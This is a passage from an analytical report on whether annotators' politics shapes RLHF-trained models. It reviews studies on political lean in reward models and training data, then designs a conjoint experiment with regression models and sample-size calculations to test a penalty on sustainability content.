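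A shared cue is a more serious concern for the sustainability result than random error. Repeating comparisons would show how much of the data is haphazard, but it would not detect a shared cue. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

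## Whether annotators' politics reaches the trained model

Many chatbots appear to lean left. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left lean in many of the answers. One common explanation is that left-leaning annotators favored left-leaning answers, and developers trained the models on those preference labels. Establishing this explanation requires showing that annotators' politics affects their labels, that training passes the effect on to the model, and that nothing else would produce the same lean.

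### A resemblance between chatbots and annotators

Early support for this explanation came from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. They compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with *N* ordered options, the match between a model and a group is

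$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{W}{N - 1}$$

where *W* is the average number of steps by which one would have to move the model's answers along the scale to reproduce the group's. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" and the model always picks the next of four options, *W* is 1 and the match is 0.67. The table gives the average match for two base models, which had learned only from internet text, and two models that their developers had also trained on human feedback.

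| Group | AI21 base model (j1-grande) | AI21 with feedback (j1-grande-v2-beta) | OpenAI base model (davinci) | OpenAI with feedback (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.805 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

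The opinions expressed by OpenAI's feedback-trained models best matched those of liberal, well-educated and high-income people. Santurkar and colleagues noted that these groups resembled the annotators OpenAI had described for InstructGPT, who were mostly young, college-educated, and White or Southeast Asian.

The shift towards liberals was only relative, because text-davinci-003 matched every group worse than davinci did, by 0.053 for liberals and 0.090 for conservatives. One reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while real groups are divided. That option tended to be the most common answer among liberals and moderates. AI21's feedback-trained model still matched moderates best, and the researchers describe it as similar to the base models. But it also shifted towards liberals, by less than OpenAI's model did. The match with liberals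 improved relative to the match with conservatives by 0.022 at AI21 and 0.037 at OpenAI.

The models' resemblance to the annotators is weak evidence that the annotators shaped the models' opinions, and Santurkar and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion. OpenAI had not disclosed the data or annotators behind its commercial models, so the people it described for InstructGPT may not have labelled the data for text-davinci-003. The comparison also rests on traits such as age, ethnicity and education, which predict an individual's politics poorly. Even on those traits, the resemblance is partial. The models matched American Buddhists, Muslims and Hindus less well, although Southeast Asia has many Buddhists and Muslims. With 60 groups to choose from, a researcher could probably find some that resemble almost any workforce.

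### Two ways into a trained model

The mathematics of RLHF shows why a model's lean need not come from its labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write down the model that this kind of training aims for. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, it implies

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{trained}}(B)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)} + \beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]$$

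Here π is the probability that a model writes a response, *r* is the reward model's score, and β sets how strongly training follows the scores. The first term on the right is the model's lean before the feedback, and the second is the lean added by the reward model. A trained model could therefore lean left even if its reward model were neutral.

The size of β determines how much a difference between annotators matters in practice. In the earlier example, left-leaning annotators choose the response emphasising sustainability 36% of the time and right-leaning annotators 28.5% of the time. Suppose a developer trains one model on each group's choices, starting from a model equally likely to write either response. With β at 1, the trained models would write the sustainability response 36% and 28.5% of the time. With β at 10, the figures would be 0.3% and 0.01%, so users would hardly ever see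 it from either model.

Groups on opposite sides of an even split would produce very different models. If one group chose a response 52% of the time and the other 48%, a β of 10 would turn these figures into 69% and 31%. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, but the calculation suggests that the direction of a group's preference can matter more than its strength. On sustainability, left-leaning and right-leaning annotators probably have preferences in the same direction.

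### Political content in the training text

A model's initial political lean presumably comes from the text it first learned from. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) estimates how political that text is. The researchers sampled documents from the non-overlapping training data of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

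In pre-training data, the text from which a model first learns language, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one, though only about 5% of documents leaned either way. A smaller share of the data for OLMo 3's later training was political, about 2.5%, but the imbalance was larger, at 6.3 to one in the example conversations and 4.5 to one in the preference data. The ratio for the preference data describes the text in the dataset, not which responses won, so it doesn't show that anyone preferred left-leaning answers.

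These ratios may be too low because the classifier, when tested on news articles, recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. It mislabelled many of the rest as neutral.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the training text with the models' positions. They asked each model about 239 policy statements from European voting guides, in many wordings, and grouped the answers into eight issues such as migration and environmental protection. The average correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data was 0.88. OLMo 3 took the same sides before its later training as after it, so feedback can't be the original source of this family's lean, though it may have strengthened it.

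The correlation is weaker evidence that the text caused the lean. Each correlation is calculated from only eight issues. The political positions in the pre-training datasets are also so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that changing the data would change the model.

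OLMo 3's early lean seems to conflict with the finding that older base models matched moderates best, but the two studies used different models and questions. Base models also follow instructions poorly and answer inconsistently, so any lean is harder to measure in them than in models trained further.

### The same preference data on different base models

Pre-training can influence the reward model too, because developers usually build it from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma-based models did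 so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

To rule out differences in the labels, the researchers trained new reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same preference data with the same settings. With one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. With a larger dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a further test, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Gemma and Llama models after that number of comparisons.

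The same annotators' choices can therefore produce reward models with different values. The experiment doesn't show that this happens with politics, because achievement and relationships don't correspond to right and left. In the results for moral vocabulary, each family of models favoured a mix of values associated with liberals and conservatives. Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists associate care and fairness mainly with liberals, and authority, loyalty and sanctity mainly with conservatives.

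Community Alignment has far more than 100,000 comparisons, so training a reward model on all of them might remove most of the base model's influence on these two values. That influence could last longer for values that few of the comparisons involve.

### Truthfulness and harmlessness as sources of a lean

The training objective can also produce a political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, so annotators' tastes played no direct part. The four training datasets covered everyday facts, science, Wikipedia entries and questions that tend to elicit false answers, and the researchers removed the few political examples. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each dataset, then tested the 12 resulting models on 13,855 pairs of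 left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the same topics. Eleven of the 12 gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score.

Fulay and colleagues considered whether wording could explain the lean. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model might learn to penalise the word and so score right-leaning statements lower. A simple model that saw only sequences of up to three words showed a similar lean on only one of the four datasets, so wording doesn't seem to explain most of the result. They do not identify the cause.

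Pre-training is one possible explanation, since Pythia was trained on text in which left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 2.6 to one. The test is another, because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides' statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more convincing.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a left lean follows from developers' goal of making models harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are central concerns of the left. Honesty means accepting the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. If Hagendorff is right, annotators' own politics matters little, because a conservative who faithfully applied a rule against hateful answers would help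 produce the same lean. The lean would then be an artefact by the definition used so far.

The weak point in this argument is its claim that the lean is inevitable. Hagendorff concedes that developers' goals leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which many conservatives value. The lean would then depend on which values developers chose, and different choices could produce a different lean. Honesty also settles fewer political questions than the argument requires. Someone can accept that humans are warming the climate and still oppose a fuel tax. In Fulay and colleagues' study, the reward models trained on truthfulness scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation and the death penalty. Hagendorff also attributes the lean mainly to later training, but OLMo 3 leaned left before that training.

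### Whose opinions reward models match

If annotators' politics passed directly into reward models, those models should resemble the annotators at least as much as the finished chatbots do. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the same 60 groups of Americans on 493 poll questions. Each reward model scored every possible answer, and a formula turned the scores into probabilities.

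The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, whereas OpenAI's models matched educated liberals. The reward models matched groups at the political extremes relatively poorly. The seven models differed widely in how well they matched people overall, but they mostly matched the same groups better than others. The average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 for political parties.

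The method may explain part of the contrast with OpenAI's models. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the formula gives them nearly equal probabilities, so the model would best match groups whose members disagree among themselves, whatever their views. A model like text-davinci-003, which nearly always picks one answer, would match groups with a clear majority view.

The result also appears to depend on the test. UltraRM, one of Elle's seven models, favoured the left when Fulay and colleagues tested it and other existing reward models on paired statements. Agreement between reward models with different training data suggests a common source, but that source could be similar annotators, similar pre-training text or the test itself. A list of the groups that a model resembles can't distinguish between these.

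### Training on liberals' and conservatives' ratings

A better test is to train models on different groups' labels and compare the results. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender. The responses came at random from a common pool, so liberals and conservatives couldn't choose different topics. Participants rated each response on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, which the instructions defined as recognising and considering the user's emotions.

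Conservatives rated the responses about 27% higher than liberals did for emotional awareness, though percentages from this kind of statistical model normally refer to the odds of giving a higher rating. The two groups' ratings for toxicity and helpfulness did not differ significantly.

Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train separate versions of seven language models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings per group. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers. On average, the versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010, which implies a margin of error of about 0.04). Training on everyone's ratings raised the score by 0.083 over no such training, so the choice of group made a considerable difference.

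This is the clearest evidence that the political make-up of the annotators can affect a trained model. But the researchers did not measure the models' political opinions, so the result doesn't show that liberals' ratings make a model more liberal. There are also ways to explain it without a difference in values:

- The judge may have favoured one side. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, but if its idea of emotional awareness is closer to that of liberals, models trained on liberals' ratings would score higher automatically.
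- Liberals' ratings may have been more consistent. On toxicity, the only quality for which the paper gives this comparison, agreement was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model usually learns more from consistent labels, whatever values they express.
- The groups may have differed in other ways, such as gender, ethnicity or country. Equal numbers of ratings don't remove those differences.

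Technical decisions had effects of a similar size. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when Ali and colleagues trained on every toxicity rating, but by only 0.158 when they reduced the ratings for each response to a majority vote. This difference of 0.084 is larger than the one between liberals' and conservatives' ratings, although the two differences concern different qualities.

The experiment also provides some evidence on whether annotators' traits affect model behaviour that the annotators did not rate. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings also reduced toxicity, by about 0.15, so training on one quality can affect another. But models trained on liberals' and conservatives' emotional-awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.50). The experiment could have missed a small effect, but nothing suggests that training on a group's ratings of one quality also gives the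 model that group's whole outlook.

### From irrelevant mentions to relevant ones

For sustainability, a more pressing concern is the carry-over that Movva and colleagues warn about, from prompts where the subject is irrelevant to prompts where it is relevant. Suppose that annotators reject sustainability content only when it strays from the request. A simple reward model could represent the loss with two penalties:

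$$r(x, y) = r_0(x, y) - a\,s(y) - b\,m(x, y)$$

Here *s* is 1 if the response emphasises sustainability, *m* is 1 if it strays from the request, and *r*₀ covers everything else. When the sustainability content is off topic, *s* and *m* are both 1, so these pairs determine only the sum of the two penalties, *a* and *b*, which has to be about 0.71 to reproduce a win rate of 33%.

The division matters when a user asks how to cut a household's emissions. A good answer emphasises sustainability but doesn't stray, so only *a* applies. If the reward model attributes the whole loss to straying, *a* is 0 and there is no penalty. If it attributes it all to the sustainability content, the good answer has a 33% chance of beating an equally good answer without such content. With an even division, the chance is 41%. Training can then magnify the error. With β at 10, half the penalty would reduce the model's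 chance of writing the sustainability answer from 50% to about 3%.

Pairs with environmental prompts could correct the mistake, because *s* and *m* differ there. But if such pairs are rare, getting them right barely raises overall accuracy, so training only weakly pushes the model to separate the penalties. Christian and colleagues cite research showing that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. A penalty on words like "sustainable" is simpler than a judgement about whether a response fits its prompt.

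The losses for other themes, however, make a reward model more likely to learn a general penalty for irrelevance. Responses about luxury, technology and community also lose in Community Alignment, and this single penalty could account for part of all these losses, while the model would have to learn penalties on topics one by one. A reward model built on a capable language model may also recognise relevance from the start. Whether a reward model learns to penalise irrelevance or particular topics therefore probably depends on its base model as well as on the data.

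Fulay and colleagues tested three existing reward models, and their results give a partial indication of how such models treat environmental content. Their regression implies that left-leaning statements scored about 1.4 points higher than right-leaning ones on climate change and 0.9 points higher on renewable energy, so these models did not generally penalize environmentalism. On taxation, right-leaning statements scored slightly higher.

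However, none of the three was trained on Community Alignment, which came later, and the statements they scored did not answer a user's request. A reward model could give a high score to a policy statement supporting renewable energy and still penalise mentions of renewable energy in advice about building a website. Neither this test nor Elle's poll questions therefore measure whether the dislike extends to prompts where sustainability is relevant. Measuring that would require a reward model trained on Community Alignment and its scores for on-topic environmental answers.

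### When a model writes the labels

Some preference labels come from AI systems instead of people. Starling, one of the reward models in Elle's study, was trained on such labels. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges responses by written principles. Ali and colleagues point out that this fixes the values in advance instead of leaving them to annotators who may disagree.

When a model writes the labels, human annotators' politics can enter only indirectly, through that model's earlier training. The written principles and the model's pre-training matter more. Zhang and colleagues' simulated annotator is an extreme case, because it chose by whatever values the researchers assigned it. If a chatbot trained on such labels leaned left, that would be very little evidence about the politics of any group of annotators.

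Model-written labels could also carry an artefact into new datasets. If a labelling model had learned to mark down every mention of sustainability, it would do so there too, including on prompts about the environment. The new datasets would then contain a bias against sustainability even if no person had judged the responses.

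## An experiment that would separate values from artefacts

An experiment could show how much of the dislike of sustainability content comes from irrelevance and how much from annotators' politics. It would have to vary three things independently: whether the response mentions sustainability, whether the prompt makes sustainability relevant, and whether the annotator leans left or right. In Community Alignment these are probably correlated, because annotators who care about the environment may have written many of the prompts where sustainability was relevant.

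### Prompts, responses and annotators

Each prompt would come in two versions. For example, both might ask what to wear to a formal dinner, with the second adding that a conservation charity is hosting it. A remark about renting an outfit would be a digression in the first version but useful in the second. The second version shouldn't ask for sustainable clothes outright, because even an annotator hostile to environmentalism would then reject a response without them for failing the request. A computer would choose the version at random, so annotators' interests couldn't affect which prompts they judge.

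In the simplest form of the experiment, both responses in a pair give the same advice in the same layout. One adds two sentences about sustainability, and the other adds two neutral sentences of the same length. The double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used could produce such pairs, though people should check that the advice is still the same.

The study should recruit equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning annotators from one country, so that it can compare the two groups without post-stratifying by politics. It should also avoid attention tests with off-topic wrong answers, which made up 9.4% of the training tasks that Zhang and colleagues set. Asking annotators to recall a detail of the prompt would check their attention without teaching them to reject digressions.

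### Themes from the other side of politics

Even a clear gap between left- and right-leaning annotators wouldn't prove that environmental values matter, because those on the right might be less tolerant of digressions or interpret the question differently.

Control themes can rule out the possibility that right-leaning annotators are only stricter about digressions. Some pairs would replace the sentences about sustainability with equally irrelevant ones about patriotism or faith, which Americans associate more with the right, or about luxury, which is associated with neither side. If right-leaning annotators are only stricter, they will reject all of these more often than left-leaning annotators do. If politics is the reason, they will rate the sentences about patriotism more favourably than left-leaning annotators do.

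Before the experiment, a separate group of people should rate how far each passage strays from the request and which side of politics it suggests. In Community Alignment, luxury loses far less than sustainability, but nobody matched the two for relevance, so it can't provide this comparison.

### The regression and its predictions

The analysis extends the earlier test for relevance by adding the annotator's politics:

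$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + z\,(\beta + \theta q + \delta g + \lambda q g)\big)$$

Here *z* is 1 if only response A mentions sustainability and −1 if only B does. The prompt variable *q* is 1 if sustainability is relevant to the prompt and 0 if it isn't. Politics, *g*, is −½ for left-leaning annotators and +½ for right-leaning ones. The intercept α allows for a habit of choosing the first response. Neither *q* nor *g* needs a term of its own, because both responses answer the same prompt and the same annotator judges both.

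As before, β is the average effect on unrelated prompts and θ is how much relevance changes it. δ is how much the effect differs between left and right on unrelated prompts. The three-way interaction, λ, shows whether that difference grows or shrinks when the subject is relevant.

The table gives invented win rates, in percent, for the response that mentions sustainability. In every row β is −0.7, so this response wins about a third of the time overall on unrelated prompts, as in Community Alignment.

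| Explanation (invented figures) | Left, irrelevant | Right, irrelevant | Left, relevant | Right, relevant | θ | δ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure relevance confound | 33 | 33 | 50 | 50 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure political explanation | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Mixture of the two | 37 | 29 | 54 | 46 | +0.7 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Dislike shared by left and right | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
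| Politics matters only when relevant | 33 | 33 | 60 | 40 | +0.7 | 0 | −0.8 |

A study that used only unrelated prompts couldn't distinguish the relevance confound from a shared dislike of the subject, since both give 33% in each group. The coefficient θ separates them. A negative δ indicates a political difference, and the mixture has both a positive θ and a negative δ. The mixture's gap of 8 percentage points on unrelated prompts is within the range of 5 to 9 estimated earlier for Community Alignment, whereas the pure political explanation requires a gap of 30.

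Researchers would fit the same equation to each control theme. If politics alone explained the preferences, patriotism might show the reverse pattern, winning 20% of the time on the left and 50% on the right, while luxury would win half the time in both groups. If relevance were the confound, all the themes would win about 33% of the time on unrelated prompts. Subtracting luxury's δ from sustainability's δ removes any general difference in how strictly left and right annotators judge digressions.

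### Random assignment and what the average means

Responses about sustainability may also be vaguer or more moralising than their rivals. Conjoint experiments deal with this problem by having people choose between options whose features vary at random. Marketing researchers have used them since the 1970s, and *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) sets out how to use them to estimate causal effects in political science. In one of the paper's experiments, participants acted as immigration officials and chose which of two immigrants to admit. The immigrants differed in nine respects, including education, profession and country of origin. An earlier study had changed an immigrant's name, face and country together, so its results couldn't show which of these mattered.

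A conjoint version of the sustainability experiment could also vary the layout, whether the passage is worded as a suggestion or a strong recommendation, and whether it replaces part of the advice, as it often did in Community Alignment. Randomly varying these features would give annotators other reasons for a choice, so someone who dislikes environmentalism wouldn't have to reveal it.

The main result of such an experiment is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). If researchers assign each feature independently, it is simply a difference between two win rates:

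$$\text{AMCE} = P(\text{wins} \mid \text{mentions sustainability}) - P(\text{wins} \mid \text{does not})$$

Hainmueller and colleagues prove that this difference estimates the causal effect without any assumption about how people decide, though they do assume that earlier choices don't influence later ones. Annotators might tire of sustainability passages, so researchers should compare each person's first choice with later ones. Annotators should also state their politics before seeing any responses, because the responses might affect what they say.

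The AMCE is smaller than the change in win rate that Movva and colleagues report, because some of the competing responses also have the feature. Suppose half of all responses mention sustainability, and those responses win 33% of comparisons with responses that don't. Responses with the feature then win 41.5% of all their comparisons, and the others win 58.5%. The AMCE is therefore −17 points, half the size of the 34-point change in win rate.

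The AMCE also depends on the mix of prompts. Under the relevance confound in the table, it would be −17 points if sustainability were never relevant and about −8 if it were relevant half the time. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend giving all combinations of features equal weight unless there is a good reason not to. A developer might have good reason to weight the results by how often users ask about the environment.

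The AMCE can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference, as Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, so a negative AMCE doesn't mean that most annotators dislike the feature. Suppose that 60% of annotators like sustainability content but let it decide only when two responses are otherwise equally good, which happens in a tenth of pairs. When only one response mentions sustainability, the other 40% always choose the one that doesn't. If half of all responses mention it, the majority raises the AMCE by 3 points and the minority lowers it by 20, which again gives −17.

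*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* defends the AMCE as a measure of how a feature affects a candidate's expected vote share. In preference data, the equivalent of vote share is the share of comparisons a response is expected to win. An ordinary reward model learns something close to this, because it fits a single score to everyone's choices. The AMCE therefore helps predict what training will reward, but it doesn't show how many annotators hold a view.

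Comparing groups by their AMCEs can also mislead when there are several themes, because each effect is measured against a baseline theme. Suppose that sustainability wins 40% of the time in both groups, while luxury wins 40% on the left and 50% on the right. With luxury as the baseline, the effect of sustainability is zero on the left and −10 percentage points on the right, even though both groups choose it equally often. Reporting each theme's win rate in each group avoids this problem.

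### How many comparisons it takes

To detect a difference *d* between two groups' win rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{d^2}$$

comparisons. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a 5-point difference near a win rate of 50%, this is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,600 comparisons per group. Five percentage points of win rate correspond to 10 points of change in win rate, the lower end of the estimated political gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 300 human judgments per feature. Split evenly between left and right, that number could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 percentage points.

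The formula assumes that every comparison comes from a different person. Repeated choices by one annotator resemble each other, so they provide less information. The required number of comparisons grows by the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of comparisons per annotator and ρ is the correlation between one person's choices. The random slopes in Community Alignment give a rough value for ρ. Annotators one standard deviation above and below the average would choose the sustainability response about 46% and 22% of the time, a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Dividing its square by the total variance of a choice gives 0.12² / (0.33 × 0.67), or about 0.065.

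| Comparisons per annotator | Design effect | Comparisons needed per group | Annotators needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3,600 | 180 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 6,700 | 134 |

More comparisons per person soon stop helping, because the study would need at least 104 people per group (1,600 × 0.065) even if each annotator made thousands. About 20 comparisons each is a reasonable compromise and also limits fatigue.

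The three-way interaction takes more data to estimate. Researchers must estimate the gap between left and right separately for relevant and irrelevant prompts, each from half the comparisons, and then subtract one gap from the other. This difference has four times the variance of the overall gap. Detecting a 5-point change in the gap therefore takes about 6,400 comparisons per group, and detecting a 2.5-point change takes about 25,600, before any allowance for repeated answers from the same annotator. That allowance can be smaller if every annotator judges both kinds of prompt, because a person's general liking for sustainability content then cancels out.

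With sustainability, patriotism and luxury as themes, two groups would need 38,400 comparisons to detect a 5-point interaction for each theme. This is about a sixth of the number in Community Alignment, so the experiment would be expensive but feasible. A smaller study could still estimate θ and δ well.

### What Community Alignment can already show

Researchers could first have new raters score the relevance of the responses in the 2,582 sets that at least ten people judged. If 13% of these sets involve sustainability, as in the English pairs, the raters would have only about 340 sets to read. If sustainability responses still lost heavily to others with the same relevance score, irrelevance couldn't be the whole explanation.

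Researchers could also use the written explanations that annotators gave for 44% of their choices, or about 103,000. Zhang and colleagues asked for these explanations in English in all five countries, so they don't need translation. In the sample of 5,000 that Movva and colleagues checked, every feature matched at least 32 explanations. If the rest are similar, several hundred or more should mention sustainability.

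Readers who don't know the annotators' politics could sort the annotators' reasons by whether they call the content irrelevant, impractical, preachy or wrong. If the relevance confound explains the pattern, annotators on the left and right should complain of irrelevance about equally often, whereas if politics explains it, more annotators on the right should disagree with the content itself. But annotators were explaining why they liked the winning response, and many never mention what was wrong with the losing ones. People can also sincerely justify choices they never made, so the reasons can support an explanation but not prove it.

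No reanalysis can supply the random assignment. The model's output determined which responses mentioned sustainability, so the theme's effect is mixed with that of anything else that differed in those responses. None of the 31 features concerns patriotism, which would be the clearest control theme, and the data don't include annotators' views on environmental policy.

Neither the shared prompts nor the annotators' own prompts allow a good estimate of λ. The shared prompts almost certainly come from the prepared set, which avoided politics, so few of them will make sustainability relevant. More of the annotators' own prompts do, but usually only one person judged each of them.
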